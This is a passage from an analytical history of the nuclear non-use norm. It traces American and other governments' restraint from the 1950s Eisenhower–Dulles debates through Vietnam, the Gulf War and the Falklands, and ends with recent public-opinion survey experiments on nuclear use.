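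The allies were harder to persuade than Dulles supposed. Late in 1953 he told the council he was quite certain the major allies understood the American view, although nobody had held formal talks with them about it, according to a record published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. That December he and Eisenhower met the British and French leaders at Bermuda. The leaders stubbornly resisted any automatic use of nuclear weapons, even if the Communists broke the truce in Korea. Churchill, who was prime minister again and had wanted to threaten Soviet cities with destruction in 1948, now predicted worldwide revulsion if the United States used nuclear weapons first, and mentioned the danger to British cities. Dulles concluded that American thinking was several years ahead of the rest of the free world.

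Churchill's position was less principled than this suggests. According to the National Security Council's record of 10 December 1953, Eisenhower said that in their last talk Churchill seemed more worried that the Americans would announce an intention to use the weapons than that they would use them. One can read this as hypocrisy, but it also shows that Churchill expected a public backlash against talk of nuclear use, even though governments were willing to plan for it.

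The campaign succeeded in military planning. In December 1954, NATO adopted the first use of tactical nuclear weapons against a Soviet conventional attack. According to a White House memorandum from that month, Eisenhower insisted that American forces must be free to use nuclear weapons first if they were to stay in Europe. The United States shipped large numbers of nuclear weapons to Europe.

Dulles himself worked to win over the public until about 1958. At a press conference in December 1954, he said that American policy would gradually include using atomic weapons as conventional ones. He argued that they were simply more destructive, and that the Allies had already flattened German cities without them. In *Foreign Affairs* in October 1957, he wrote that new designs could confine blast and radiation largely to the target, so that using them "need not involve vast destruction". In effect,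 he wanted small nuclear weapons to stop counting as weapons of mass destruction.

Tannenwald thinks a primary aim of these speeches was to overcome revulsion at home and among the allied publics, though they might also have been meant for Moscow, since a threat to use the bomb is more believable from a government that calls it ordinary. The private records support her view. In May 1957 Dulles told the council that Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, believed for religious reasons that using nuclear weapons was wrong, and that the United States could not ignore such opinion. He said that the world was not yet ready for nuclear weapons in local wars, and that a country that used them would look like a ruthless military power, as Germany had. He still expected opinion to change one day.

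### Indochina and the Taiwan Strait

While the campaign was under way, American leaders considered using nuclear weapons during crises in Asia. In the spring of 1954, Vietnamese Communist forces besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in northern Vietnam. American officials discussed rescuing it with air strikes, possibly atomic ones. Tannenwald cites the episode as one in which Eisenhower and Dulles connected hostile public opinion with a taboo they resented. But Eisenhower did not send conventional bombers either. He wanted allies to join him, Britain refused, and the garrison surrendered in May. Since the United States stayed out of the battle, the fact that it didn't use nuclear weapons there is weak evidence of how it regarded them.

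The crises over Taiwan are more informative, because the United States had committed to defending the island. In September 1954 China began shelling Quemoy and Matsu, small islands near its coast that Taiwan's Nationalist government held. Dulles gave his December press conference on atomic weapons during this crisis, and in March 1955 Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use such weapons just as one would use a bullet. China then offered talks, and Eisenhower did not have to act on the remark.

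In August 1958 China shelled the islands again. American officers had a plan to launch atomic strikes, pause in the hope that China would stop, and strike again if it did not. Dulles, who had spent five years arguing that these weapons were ordinary, asked the military leaders whether it was right to depend on them so heavily if the expected hostile reaction, especially among allies, would keep the United States from using them anywhere except in NATO's area or in reply to a Soviet attack. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, answered that they were partly in a war of nerves and that Communists had inspired the opposition in Japan. If the attack continued, he said, the United States would have to choose between using nuclear weapons and losing the islands, and with them Taiwan.

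Eisenhower decided that any first response would be conventional. American warships escorted the Nationalists' supply convoys, the islands held out, and the shelling eased in October. As with the Berlin airlift ten years earlier, a conventional alternative worked well enough that the president never had to make the choice Burke described. But the military case for using nuclear weapons was much stronger than it had been in Korea. The man who had done most to make them ordinary was now asking whether the country could use them.

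### Three sources of pressure

Tannenwald attributes the growth of the norm to a worldwide grassroots movement against nuclear weapons, Cold War power politics, and continuing efforts by non-nuclear states to delegitimise the weapons. She adds that leaders such as Truman made a difference, and that repeated non-use can become an obligation, whatever the original reason for it.

The movement was slow to start. Surveys shortly after the war found that about 86% of Americans approved of the bombing of Japan, and the public was mostly quiet about the weapons until the early 1950s. Fallout, the radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion scatters downwind, changed this more than anything else.

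On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with a force of about 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, well outside the area the Americans had declared dangerous. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September.

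The accident harmed people who were not at war with anyone, which made it hard to treat nuclear weapons as a purely military matter. Scientists and peace groups then explained that the danger extended beyond the Pacific. By July 1953 researchers had already found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. Albert Schweitzer, the physician and humanitarian, broadcast appeals against testing in 1957, and new organisations such as Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament held marches and collected petitions. Some protesters sailed into the test zones.

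Tannenwald thinks the movement's main achievement was to make people see the weapon as a poison rather than a very large explosive. This mattered because there was already a norm against poison. Armies had used gas in the First World War but mostly avoided it in the Second, and Franklin Roosevelt had called it "terrible and inhumane". After Hiroshima, the War Department and General Groves had already played down reports of radiation sickness, apparently because the comparison with gas made them uneasy.

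Under this pressure, the National Security Council was discussing a moratorium on tests within three months of Bravo, though the Defense Department opposed one. A 1955 intelligence estimate reported growing public demands for a way to ensure that nobody would use nuclear weapons in war, and from the mid-1950s polls showed that most Americans supported a no-first-use policy. In August 1958 Eisenhower heard an enthusiastic report on new thermonuclear weapons and replied that they were not as powerful as world opinion. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing later that year.

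A person could oppose nuclear tests because fallout contaminated milk and still favour using a small nuclear bomb on a Chinese airfield. Dulles's 1957 article tried to win over such people by promising weapons with little fallout. Few seem to have been persuaded, which suggests that by then the objection had spread from radiation to nuclear weapons in general. But these weapons were still largely undeveloped, and people may not have believed him.

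Dulles was complaining about a taboo in February and March 1953, a year before Bravo. Fallout therefore cannot explain why he faced a taboo when he began his campaign against it, though it can help explain why the campaign failed.

Cold War diplomacy fits the earlier date better. The Soviet Union regularly proposed a ban on nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, while building its own. It had a larger army but fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so a ban would have weakened it less. In 1950 the Communist-led World Peace Council launched the Stockholm appeal to prohibit the weapons, which about 500 million people reportedly signed. China's leaders promoted the appeal, hoping to discourage the United States from using atomic weapons in Korea. When Dulles said in 1953 that the Soviets had succeeded in setting the bomb apart from other weapons, he probably had such campaigns in mind.

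The third source of pressure worked mainly through the United Nations. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, called for the elimination of atomic weapons and other weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, which officially put the bomb in the same class as gas. The United States itself helped create this obstacle. Vannevar Bush, the government's leading science administrator, had drafted the original phrase in 1945 and later said he had been thinking chiefly of biological weapons.

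Non-nuclear countries used the UN to keep nuclear weapons under discussion. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing a month after the Bravo test, and American officials felt obliged to keep taking part in disarmament talks that they did not expect to succeed. But most of the evidence for this influence comes from later years. The newly independent states did not have the votes to pass resolutions against nuclear use until 1961.

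Tannenwald argues that opposition to nuclear weapons was more than Soviet propaganda. Japanese fishermen, Indian diplomats and British clergymen were making similar claims for their own reasons, which made the Soviet claims difficult to dismiss. She accepts that Soviet diplomacy alone would not have produced the norm, and the United States reacted to the propaganda by defending nuclear weapons harder. Her argument seems right for the years after 1954. For 1953, the evidence points more towards frightened allies than towards a moral movement, and the American public was still fairly willing to see the bomb used.

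### "None" and "a few"

None of these pressures explains why the norm came to forbid every nuclear weapon. It could have forbidden only hydrogen bombs, or only attacks on cities, and allowed small bombs on battlefields. At the end of the decade, the economist Thomas Schelling offered an explanation that did not depend on morality.

Suppose two countries are fighting a limited war and both would rather keep it limited, but they do not trust each other and can hardly negotiate. Each will observe a limit only if it expects the other to do the same, so the limit has to be one that both can identify without discussion. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. "No nuclear weapons" is a focal point because anyone can tell whether a country has kept to it. "A few nuclear weapons" is not a focal point, because it leaves open how many weapons are allowed, of what size, and against which targets.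 A country that has exploded three has no obvious way to show that it will stop there, and its enemy has no particular reason to stop at three in reply.

This holds even though a very low-yield nuclear bomb may do less damage than an ordinary air raid. Nuclear and conventional weapons differ in kind, whereas any permitted yield would be an arbitrary number. Schelling also warned that one limited use could set a precedent for others. The 1958 plan for the Taiwan Strait illustrates his concern. It depended on China recognising a new limit during a pause after the first atomic strikes, when the Americans would have just broken the old one.

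Tannenwald objects that focal points are not natural. What stands out depends on history and politics, and in 1945 the Air Force saw the atomic bomb as more of what it had been doing to Japanese cities with incendiaries. Dulles would have agreed that people had made the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, which is why he thought they could unmake it. Tannenwald seems to be right about this, but Schelling's argument better explains why the line was so hard to move once it existed. Eisenhower's distinction between general war and "minor affairs" never became a rival to it, perhaps because any government can call its own war a major one.

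Schelling's reasoning fits a war between two nuclear powers best. An enemy with no bomb, like the Vietnamese Communists, could not have answered a nuclear attack with a larger one. The only reason to respect the line between conventional and nuclear weapons would then be fear of the precedent that crossing it would set for other countries and later wars.

### Poor targets, scarce bombs and Soviet retaliation

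The rival explanation is that American leaders did not use nuclear weapons because it would not have been to their country's advantage. There were few good targets, the bombs were needed for Europe, and the Soviet Union might have hit back. Scott Sagan makes a version of this case when he calls non-use a tradition based on prudence.

Military and strategic concerns explain very well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea. Collins and Hull both doubted that the bomb would work against entrenched troops. According to an excerpt from the National Security Council's minutes, Bradley doubted in May 1953 that any of the airfields the council was considering was a useful atomic target. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs had wanted to keep their strength for Europe, and in 1953 Eisenhower feared for Japan. Together, these reasons would probably have prevented nuclear use in Korea even if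 nobody had felt any revulsion at the bomb.

The practical reasons for not using nuclear weapons did not hold equally well through the decade. By the official count, the American stockpile grew to about 1,200 weapons in 1953 and more than 7,000 in 1958, so scarcity no longer explained restraint. Burke and his colleagues did not complain of poor targets in the Taiwan Strait. The risk of Soviet retaliation, however, became a stronger reason every year, since the Soviet arsenal was growing and Moscow was allied with China. Opinion hostile to nuclear weapons grew over the same years, so we cannot tell from the crises of the 1950s how much each contributed.

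Leaders often mentioned public opinion in private, which slightly favours Tannenwald's account. She replies to Sagan that the people involved spoke of a taboo, with a sense of obligation, and did not regard non-use as merely prudent. This is only partly true of Eisenhower and Dulles, who spoke of a taboo that obliged others and treated it as a disadvantage to themselves. Tannenwald herself says that they adapted to public pressure without sharing the belief behind it. A norm can restrain a leader who does not share it, but only as long as the people who do can punish him for breaking it.

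The two explanations also depend on each other. If non-use becomes an obligation through repetition, it matters little that the first few cases resulted from a lack of good targets and a shortage of bombs. The Joint Chiefs saw this in 1953, when they worried about the precedent Korea had set. If the norm formed this way, it also owed a good deal to luck. Tannenwald suggests it might have developed quite differently, or not at all, if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

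In July 1959, State Department officials argued that American policy should no longer assume nuclear weapons were conventional from a military point of view. The government was still divided over this when Eisenhower left office in January 1961, with more than 18,000 nuclear weapons in the stockpile.

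## 1961 to 1991: treaties, Vietnam and the Gulf War

In the speech that opened his election campaign, *Remarks in Cadillac Square, Detroit* (7 September 1964), President Lyndon Johnson said that "there is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon." He added that no nation had "loosed the atom against another" for 19 years, and that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Nine years earlier, President Eisenhower had said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons as one would use a bullet.

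Johnson was campaigning against Senator Barry Goldwater, who wanted to give NATO's commander more freedom to use small nuclear weapons. NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear Arms* reported Johnson's remark as an indirect reply to Goldwater. Goldwater's running mate, William Miller, complained that help might come too late if a commander under attack had to reach Johnson "driving his car at 100 miles an hour in Texas", according to Time's *The Fear & the Facts*. Two days after the speech, Johnson telephoned his labor secretary, Willard Wirtz. He said that if Democrats kept talking about contaminated milk and two-headed babies, voters would "know who they ought to be scared of without our ever saying so", as reproduced in the historian KC Johnson's *LBJ & Willard Wirtz, 9 Sept. 1964*.

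The speech is therefore weak evidence of what Johnson himself believed, but better evidence of what he thought voters believed. In 1948 a State Department official had predicted that the public might force a reluctant president to use the bomb. By 1964 Johnson expected to win votes by warning against its use. But he did not promise never to use the bomb, and he introduced the warning with an argument about retaliation, saying that 100 million Americans would die in a first exchange with the Soviet Union.

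### What the new rules prohibited

By then governments had begun to write limits on nuclear weapons into treaties, pledges and military procedures.

| Measure | What it prohibited | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Coded locks on American weapons in Europe, from 1962 | Nothing in law, but troops could not arm a weapon without the code | Any use that the president ordered |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests, and use in war |
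| Latin American nuclear-free zone, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in member countries and, under a protocol, their use against members | Use against countries that had not fully joined |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by non-nuclear members | Possession and use by the five recognised nuclear states |
| No-first-use pledges by China (1964) and the Soviet Union (1982) | Any first use | Withdrawal of the pledge, which Russia later chose |
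| American, British and French assurances, from 1978 | Use against non-nuclear members of the NPT | Use against a member that attacked in alliance with a nuclear state |

The test ban ended most of the fallout that had started the protests of the 1950s, but countries kept developing new weapons by testing underground. The NPT also committed its members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, finds an implicit promise in the treaty that nuclear states will not attack members that have given up the bomb. The later assurances made this promise explicit, but only in declarations that a government could withdraw.

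The locks guarded against a different danger, that someone other than the president would start a nuclear war. Presidential control was less complete than Johnson's campaign suggested. Eisenhower had secretly authorized some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. Johnson kept this arrangement, although he told the Detroit crowd that no president could divest himself of responsibility for the decision to use them.

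Tannenwald argues that agreements of this kind shifted the burden of proof, because they multiplied the places where a government would have to defend a decision to use nuclear weapons. That seems right for small wars. But none of the Western commitments restricted NATO's plan to use nuclear weapons first against a Soviet invasion. The law still has a similar gap. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that nuclear use would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held when a state's survival was at stake.

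### Vietnam under Johnson

The United States fought in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973 and lost about 58,000 soldiers without saving South Vietnam. North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons. Tannenwald regards the war as a hard test for the taboo because low-yield weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought such attacks might have killed fewer people than the actual war did. He also recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear response had mattered very little.

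Officials worried more that China would send its army, as it had in Korea, and that the United States might then have to choose between using nuclear weapons and losing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought this risk was smaller than the civilians did, and the consequences troubled them less. In March 1964 they advised that nuclear attacks were far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese offensive. They added that the possibility of using nuclear weapons was "why we spend billions to have them", repeating a complaint the armed services had made since 1948. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, later said that their cavalier attitude had appalled him.

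The recorded objections to using nuclear weapons were both moral and political. In April 1964 Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told the National Security Council that Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, had argued passionately that nuclear war in Asia would be wrong. In February 1965 George Ball, Rusk's deputy, warned Johnson that using nuclear weapons against China would probably draw in the Soviet Union and would expose the United States to the charge that it was willing to use them only against people who were not white.

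McNamara and Rusk later claimed firmer principles. McNamara said that he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, and that they had agreed. Rusk wrote that he would not have taken part in ordering a first strike, except perhaps against a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe. He opposed nuclear use in Vietnam because of fallout, political costs and, above all, the killing of civilians. Both men were recalling these views after a failed war, when they had reason to defend their records. But McNamara had also said of nuclear weapons in November 1964, in a meeting where he had no audience to impress, that he "could not imagine a case where they would be considered".

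In 1965, Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon, gave State Department planners a briefing promoting nuclear weapons for limited wars. Some of his designs were hypothetical devices in which a nuclear explosion would drive metal projectiles or a conventional payload at the target. The explosion would take place high above the battlefield, so people below would feel only conventional effects. The planners were curious about the engineering but unanimously opposed the weapons. They remained opposed when Cohen described a version in which the nuclear explosion would happen in the United States.

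Cohen concluded that the taboo was on detonating a nuclear explosive in anger, whatever the effects or location. His story comes from a memoir and portrays him as the rational one, but it distinguishes an objection to civilian deaths from an objection to any nuclear use. If the planners had objected to nuclear weapons because they kill too many civilians, Cohen's designs should have interested them. The planners may still have had strategic reasons for rejecting them. Schelling argued that the line between no nuclear explosions and some is useful because it has no exceptions, so a clever device that crossed it would have damaged it as much as a crude one.

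Other officials wrote about the idea, usually to dismiss it. In September 1967 the deputy national security adviser listed seven ways to make more spectacular progress in the war. The last, which he marked "virtually unthinkable", was to create a wasteland in southern North Vietnam with low-yield nuclear weapons. In March 1968 a group of elder statesmen advising Johnson concluded that nuclear use was unthinkable, apparently without discussing it.

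In early 1968, the US government came closest to a real study of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. North Vietnamese forces had surrounded about 6,000 marines and other troops at Khe Sanh, and President Johnson feared a defeat like the French one at Dien Bien Phu. He repeatedly asked his generals to assure him that they could hold the base with conventional forces, because he did not want to face a decision about nuclear weapons. On 1 February, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked the commander in Vietnam, General William Westmoreland, about nuclear options. Westmoreland set up a secret group to study them. He thought this was only prudent, and later wrote that a few small nuclear weapons, or even the threat of them, might have ended the war quickly.

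Washington shut the group down because it feared a leak. Rumours got out anyway and caused an outcry, and the White House and Pentagon denied that they were considering nuclear weapons. The marines held the base with the help of very heavy conventional bombing. Johnson's anxious questions suggest that he might have considered the bomb if the answer had been different. They also show that he wanted to avoid using it and was willing to commit other forces to do so.

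The weapons he gave up may have been of little use. In 1967 four scientists who advised the Pentagon, including the physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, studied the use of tactical nuclear weapons in South-East Asia. They concluded that such weapons would bring no decisive advantage even if only the United States used them, and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the Soviet Union or China supplied tactical nuclear weapons to the other side. Guerrillas hidden in forest were poor targets. This weakens Tannenwald's claim that Vietnam was a hard test, but it does not explain why State Department planners rejected weapons that Cohen presented as more useful than ordinary explosives.

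The political scientist Paul C. Avey explains why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam without appealing to a taboo. In *Additional Cases*, an appendix to his 2019 book on wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states, he points out that North Vietnam never endangered American territory or any position outside the region, and could not decisively defeat the American army. In Avey's general theory, leaders consider nuclear weapons more seriously as the military benefit grows, and in Vietnam the benefit was small compared with the drawbacks. This explanation is simple, but it fits less well with the view of the Joint Chiefs, who thought nuclear weapons would help if China joined the war.

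### Vietnam under Nixon

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 and had few of his predecessors' scruples. He wanted a "knockout blow" and believed nuclear threats had ended the Korean War. According to his later account, even before his inauguration he considered using nuclear weapons or bombing North Vietnam's dikes. He decided against both because the uproar at home and abroad would have damaged American foreign policy, including the better relations he wanted with Moscow and Beijing.

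That autumn Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few aides prepared a plan called Duck Hook for a sudden escalation. It included massive bombing of Hanoi and the port of Haiphong, mining of harbours, destruction of the dikes and a ground invasion. The planners considered using nuclear weapons to close the main passes on the supply route to the south. An even more secret study examined using them on the railway lines from China. H. R. Haldeman, the White House chief of staff, said that Kissinger had lobbied for nuclear options in the spring and autumn. Kissinger said in 1985 that there had never been a concrete occasion when the government considered using nuclear weapons.

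Nixon cancelled Duck Hook after huge demonstrations against the war in October 1969. His secretaries of state and defense, who learned of the plan late, had advised against it because the public opposed escalation. Two scientists who consulted on the nuclear targeting opposed it on military and moral grounds. Haldeman was apparently worried about the 1972 election. Also in October 1969, Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert as a signal to Moscow.

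Tannenwald concludes that the taboo constrained Nixon, as it had Eisenhower, because other people held it, but the evidence is thinner than she suggests. The demonstrators wanted the war to end and knew nothing of the nuclear part of Duck Hook. Nixon also gave up the conventional parts, so his decision in 1969 is mainly evidence that escalation of any kind had become too politically damaging. His actions in 1972 are a little more informative. He mined Haiphong and bombed Hanoi heavily but did not use nuclear weapons. Since he carried out much of the conventional plan despite public anger, something else must have kept him from carrying out the nuclear part. It could have been the taboo, the new relationship with China, or the fact that conventional bombing was achieving what he wanted.

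### Tradition or taboo

Paul (2010) objects to the word "taboo" because of episodes like these. In *Taboo or tradition*, he argues that a taboo by its nature forbids people to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states plan for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises. He had used the word loosely himself in 1995. He argues instead that leaders deter themselves because they foresee that the horrendous effects of nuclear weapons would damage the reputation of a state that used them. Each time leaders do so, they strengthen a tradition of non-use, which partly explains why nuclear states have not used the bomb against countries without it.

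Paul's point about discussion carries some weight against a strict taboo, since a full taboo should have prevented Westmoreland's study group and the nuclear studies for Duck Hook. But Washington closed the study group within days, and Nixon kept the Duck Hook studies from his own secretary of defense. People do not usually hide prudent contingency planning from colleagues who have the clearance to see it. Paul's account also depends on morality more than he acknowledges. Using a weapon harms a country's reputation only if other people think its use is wrong, or at least reckless, so his account presupposes something like the norm that Tannenwald describes. Tannenwald and Paul differ over how far leaders themselves shared that belief. The cases of Rusk and McNamara support Tannenwald, and Nixon's supports Paul.

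### The Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The United States led a coalition to expel Iraqi forces and went to war on 17 January 1991, with nearly a thousand American and allied nuclear weapons aboard ships in the region. Iraq had the world's fourth largest army, some experts feared heavy American casualties, and many officials expected Iraq to use chemical weapons.

In mid-October the defense secretary, Richard Cheney, asked General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about nuclear options. "Let's not even think about nukes," Powell replied. Cheney still wanted the question examined, so Powell had a few officers work out what a nuclear attack on Iraqi troops would require. According to Powell's memoir, seriously damaging just one armoured division spread across the desert would have taken many small nuclear weapons. Powell showed Cheney the analysis and then had it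 destroyed.

This result counts against Tannenwald's claim that a small nuclear weapon would have been useful in the desert. Some press reports at the time suggested that nuclear weapons might even have reduced the total number of deaths, but Powell's officers did not find that they would bring an easy victory. Powell had opposed using them before his officers did the analysis, so it cannot explain his initial opposition, but it would have been enough on its own to rule them out.

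Two months later, at Camp David in December 1990, President George H. W. Bush privately decided that the United States would not retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical ones. This decision is harder to explain by how useful the weapons would have been. American planners and several nuclear agencies had studied nuclear retaliation for exactly that case, and Bush ruled it out before he could know how the war would go. The plans of the American command for the region contained no nuclear options.

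The administration let Iraq believe otherwise. Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister in Geneva on 9 January and warned of a terrible response if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. He left open whether the response would be nuclear, a policy he later called "calculated ambiguity". Iraq had joined the NPT and had no nuclear-armed ally in the war, so the American assurance to non-nuclear members appeared to cover it. Washington could have replied that Iraq had forfeited this protection by secretly trying to build a bomb. Baker was implying a nuclear threat that President Bush had decided not to carry out. The norm may have led Bush to rule out nuclear use, but it had not made the threat unacceptable.

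Officials explained themselves in ways that Eisenhower's officials never had. William Webster, the director of the CIA, said that breaking the taboo would be so appalling that the government should not consider it. John Sununu, the conservative White House chief of staff, reportedly said of tactical nuclear weapons, "we just don't do things like that." An army planner worried about losing the moral high ground, which could have broken up the coalition. Tannenwald thinks the taboo had become part of how Americans saw themselves, as well as a constraint they had to take into account. Some of these remarks were public and easy to make. Sununu's remark is more persuasive than Webster's because he gave no reason, and people who observe a taboo seldom feel they need one.

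A simpler explanation is that the United States did not need nuclear weapons. Tannenwald accepts this, but argues that decades of stigma had led officials to rank nuclear weapons as a last resort before they asked what they needed. She is right that having alternatives does not explain why leaders preferred them. The United States spent more than five months moving about half a million troops to the Gulf, which was slow and expensive. But it would have needed an army to occupy Kuwait even if it had used nuclear weapons, so the preference for conventional force added less time and expense than it seems to have.

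In the Gulf War, coalition forces used fuel-air explosives. Military officials compared their blast over a wide area to that of a small nuclear bomb. The coalition also destroyed much of Iraq's electricity and water supply, and many civilians later died of disease and lack of clean water. Tannenwald suggests that the taboo helped make such methods look acceptable because they were not nuclear. If she is right, a norm against one weapon can restrain governments without making them much less destructive.

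*The Contingent Taboo*, Scott Sagan's contribution to a symposium on Tannenwald's book, reflects his view that non-use rests on prudence, which depends on circumstances. Circumstances in the Gulf made restraint easy, since the war was over in six weeks with fewer than 400 American dead. Thousands of deaths from nerve gas would have properly tested Bush's December decision against nuclear retaliation. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment that Sagan later ran with two colleagues, found only a weak aversion to nuclear use among Americans, so the public might not have held Bush to his decision. He had at least considered the bad case and chosen restraint, which is more than most leaders in this history did. But only a few advisers knew of the decision, and he could easily have reversed it.

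### Attacks on nuclear states in 1973 and 1982

Paul examined the norm from the perspective of non-nuclear states. By his count, nuclear and non-nuclear states had fought ten significant wars by 1995, and the non-nuclear side had started five of them. He asked why the leaders who started these wars had not been more afraid, and studied two cases closely, partly by interviewing officials who had taken part.

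Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. According to one account that Paul cites, Israel by then had 20 to 25 nuclear weapons, and missiles that could reach the main Arab capitals. Egyptian leaders knew about the programme and had argued over whether to ask Moscow for nuclear protection. President Anwar Sadat chose a limited war instead. His army would cross the Suez Canal, capture the Israeli defensive line on the far bank and stop. He hoped three weeks of fighting would bring in the superpowers and force Israel to negotiate. He and his advisers calculated that Israel would use nuclear weapons only if its own heartland was in grave danger, and not to keep the Sinai, which it had occupied only since 1967.

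Paul infers that the taboo reassured them, but the reasoning he reports does not require a taboo. An Egyptian who thought Israel perfectly ruthless could still have expected it to save its nuclear weapons for a threat to its existence. Saad el-Shazly, the Egyptian chief of staff, also gave a more ordinary reason for the limited plan, writing that Egypt's forces could not manage a larger attack. Alexander Lanoszka, reviewing Avey's book for War on the Rocks, notes that Israel had acquired the weapons too recently for its leaders to have fully absorbed a taboo. Arms Control Wonk (2013) also questions the rational account, because nobody can safely assume a war will stay limited. If so, Sadat took a larger risk than either theory allows for.

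The Falklands War is better evidence for Paul's view. When Argentina seized the islands from Britain in April 1982, its military government did not expect Britain to fight. Its diplomats had predicted sanctions and a break in relations, and Britain was withdrawing its one regular warship from the area. But the junta did consider whether Britain might use nuclear weapons if it were losing the conventional battle. Officials told Paul they had thought this highly improbable because breaking the taboo would anger the world. They also expected the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent it, and the islands had little economic or strategic value to Britain.

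Argentina had not joined the NPT or fully joined the Latin American nuclear-free zone, so its confidence had to rest on something weaker than a formal promise. Still, Paul interviewed these men eight years after they had lost the war, and they had a motive to present their gamble as carefully considered. Avey accepts that the junta discussed the matter and interprets the discussion as an estimate of British costs and benefits. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* describes this as his argument about non-nuclear leaders in general. But world anger is one of those costs, and Avey himself lists global opinion against nuclear weapons among the restraints Argentina could count on.

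Britain's attitude is less certain than the Argentines supposed. Some British warships sailed with nuclear depth charges aboard. The government moved them to the aircraft carriers, which could store them more safely, and later back to Britain. Lawrence Freedman, who wrote the official history, found no reference to anyone considering their use. But Michael Quinlan, a former defence official, recalled Margaret Thatcher telling him that she would have been willing to face nuclear use if Britain had lost a carrier. Argentina never hit one. After the war, according to the former Argentine diplomat Julio Carasales, some Argentines wished their country had its own bomb, because the fear of British nuclear weapons had put their forces at a disadvantage. This suggests that they did not trust the taboo to protect them.

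### Where a norm adds to the explanation

- **Vietnam under Johnson.** A norm adds the most here. Poor targets and the fear of war with China would probably have prevented nuclear use without it, but they do not explain why officials avoided even studying the option, or why they rejected Cohen's devices.
- **Vietnam under Nixon.** A norm held by other people helps to explain his secrecy and his rejection of nuclear weapons before taking office. It adds little to the cancellation of Duck Hook, which opposition to the war itself can explain.
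- **The Gulf War.** Conventional superiority explains why the United States did not use nuclear weapons on the battlefield. A norm is more helpful in explaining Bush's decision about chemical attack, although a president confident of winning had other reasons to avoid a nuclear reply.
- **The 1973 war.** A norm adds almost nothing. Egypt's limited aims and Israel's limited stake in the Sinai are sufficient.
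- **The Falklands War.** A norm probably made Argentina somewhat more confident. On the British side, the islands' small value and the success of the conventional campaign are enough to account for restraint.

*Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) insists on separating the harm retaliation would do from its credibility, but during the Vietnam and Gulf wars leaders mentioned both less often than the political damage that using nuclear weapons would do among allies and voters. Scholars who attribute non-use to prudence and those who attribute it to morality can both cite this concern as evidence. None of Johnson, Nixon, Bush or Thatcher faced the kind of war that would let historians tell the two motives apart, one in which a nuclear-armed government could avert disaster only with nuclear weapons and its enemy could not retaliate in kind.

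## 2013 to 2026: experiments on publics and officials

No war has separated the prudent motives for nuclear restraint from the moral ones, so political scientists have tried to separate them with survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read versions of a fictional news story or memo that differ in one detail. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, that detail probably caused the difference. The drawback is that respondents know nobody will die, whatever they answer.

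### A bomb laboratory in Syria

For *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and the political scientist Benjamin Valentino wrote a scenario about an al-Qaeda atomic bomb laboratory in Syria. They varied how much better a nuclear strike would be than a conventional one at destroying it. In another version, American respondents read that the United States had already destroyed the laboratory with a nuclear weapon, killing 1,000 civilians, and said whether they approved. Press said in Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms* that the three had expected a strong aversion to using nuclear weapons and wanted to know how large an incentive would overcome it.

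The aversion to using nuclear weapons was weak. People became much more willing to use them as the weapons' military advantage grew, which a taboo should have prevented. Even opponents seemed to object mainly because they feared setting a precedent.

In *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (2024), the political scientist Joshua Schwartz measured the effect of the word "nuclear" more directly, reusing the laboratory story with the Islamic State in place of al-Qaeda. Among American respondents who read that the United States had destroyed the laboratory with nuclear weapons, 62.9% approved, compared with 72.8% of those who read that it had used conventional weapons. The difference of about ten percentage points shows an aversion to the weapon itself, but a much weaker one than one would expect of a taboo.

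### Twenty thousand soldiers or an Iranian city

A terrorist bomb laboratory is an unusually attractive target. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) used a much grimmer scenario, modelled on Truman's position in 1945. According to War on the Rocks, Iran has started a war in this scenario that has killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can invade, which would kill another 20,000 Americans, or try to end the war with an air strike on a major Iranian city. The strike might be nuclear, killing either 100,000 or 2 million civilians, or conventional, killing 100,000.

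About 60% of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people, and almost 60% still approved when the toll was 2 million. Sagan told an audience that the difference was statistically insignificant, but he found it politically very significant "that people didn't drop off" (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

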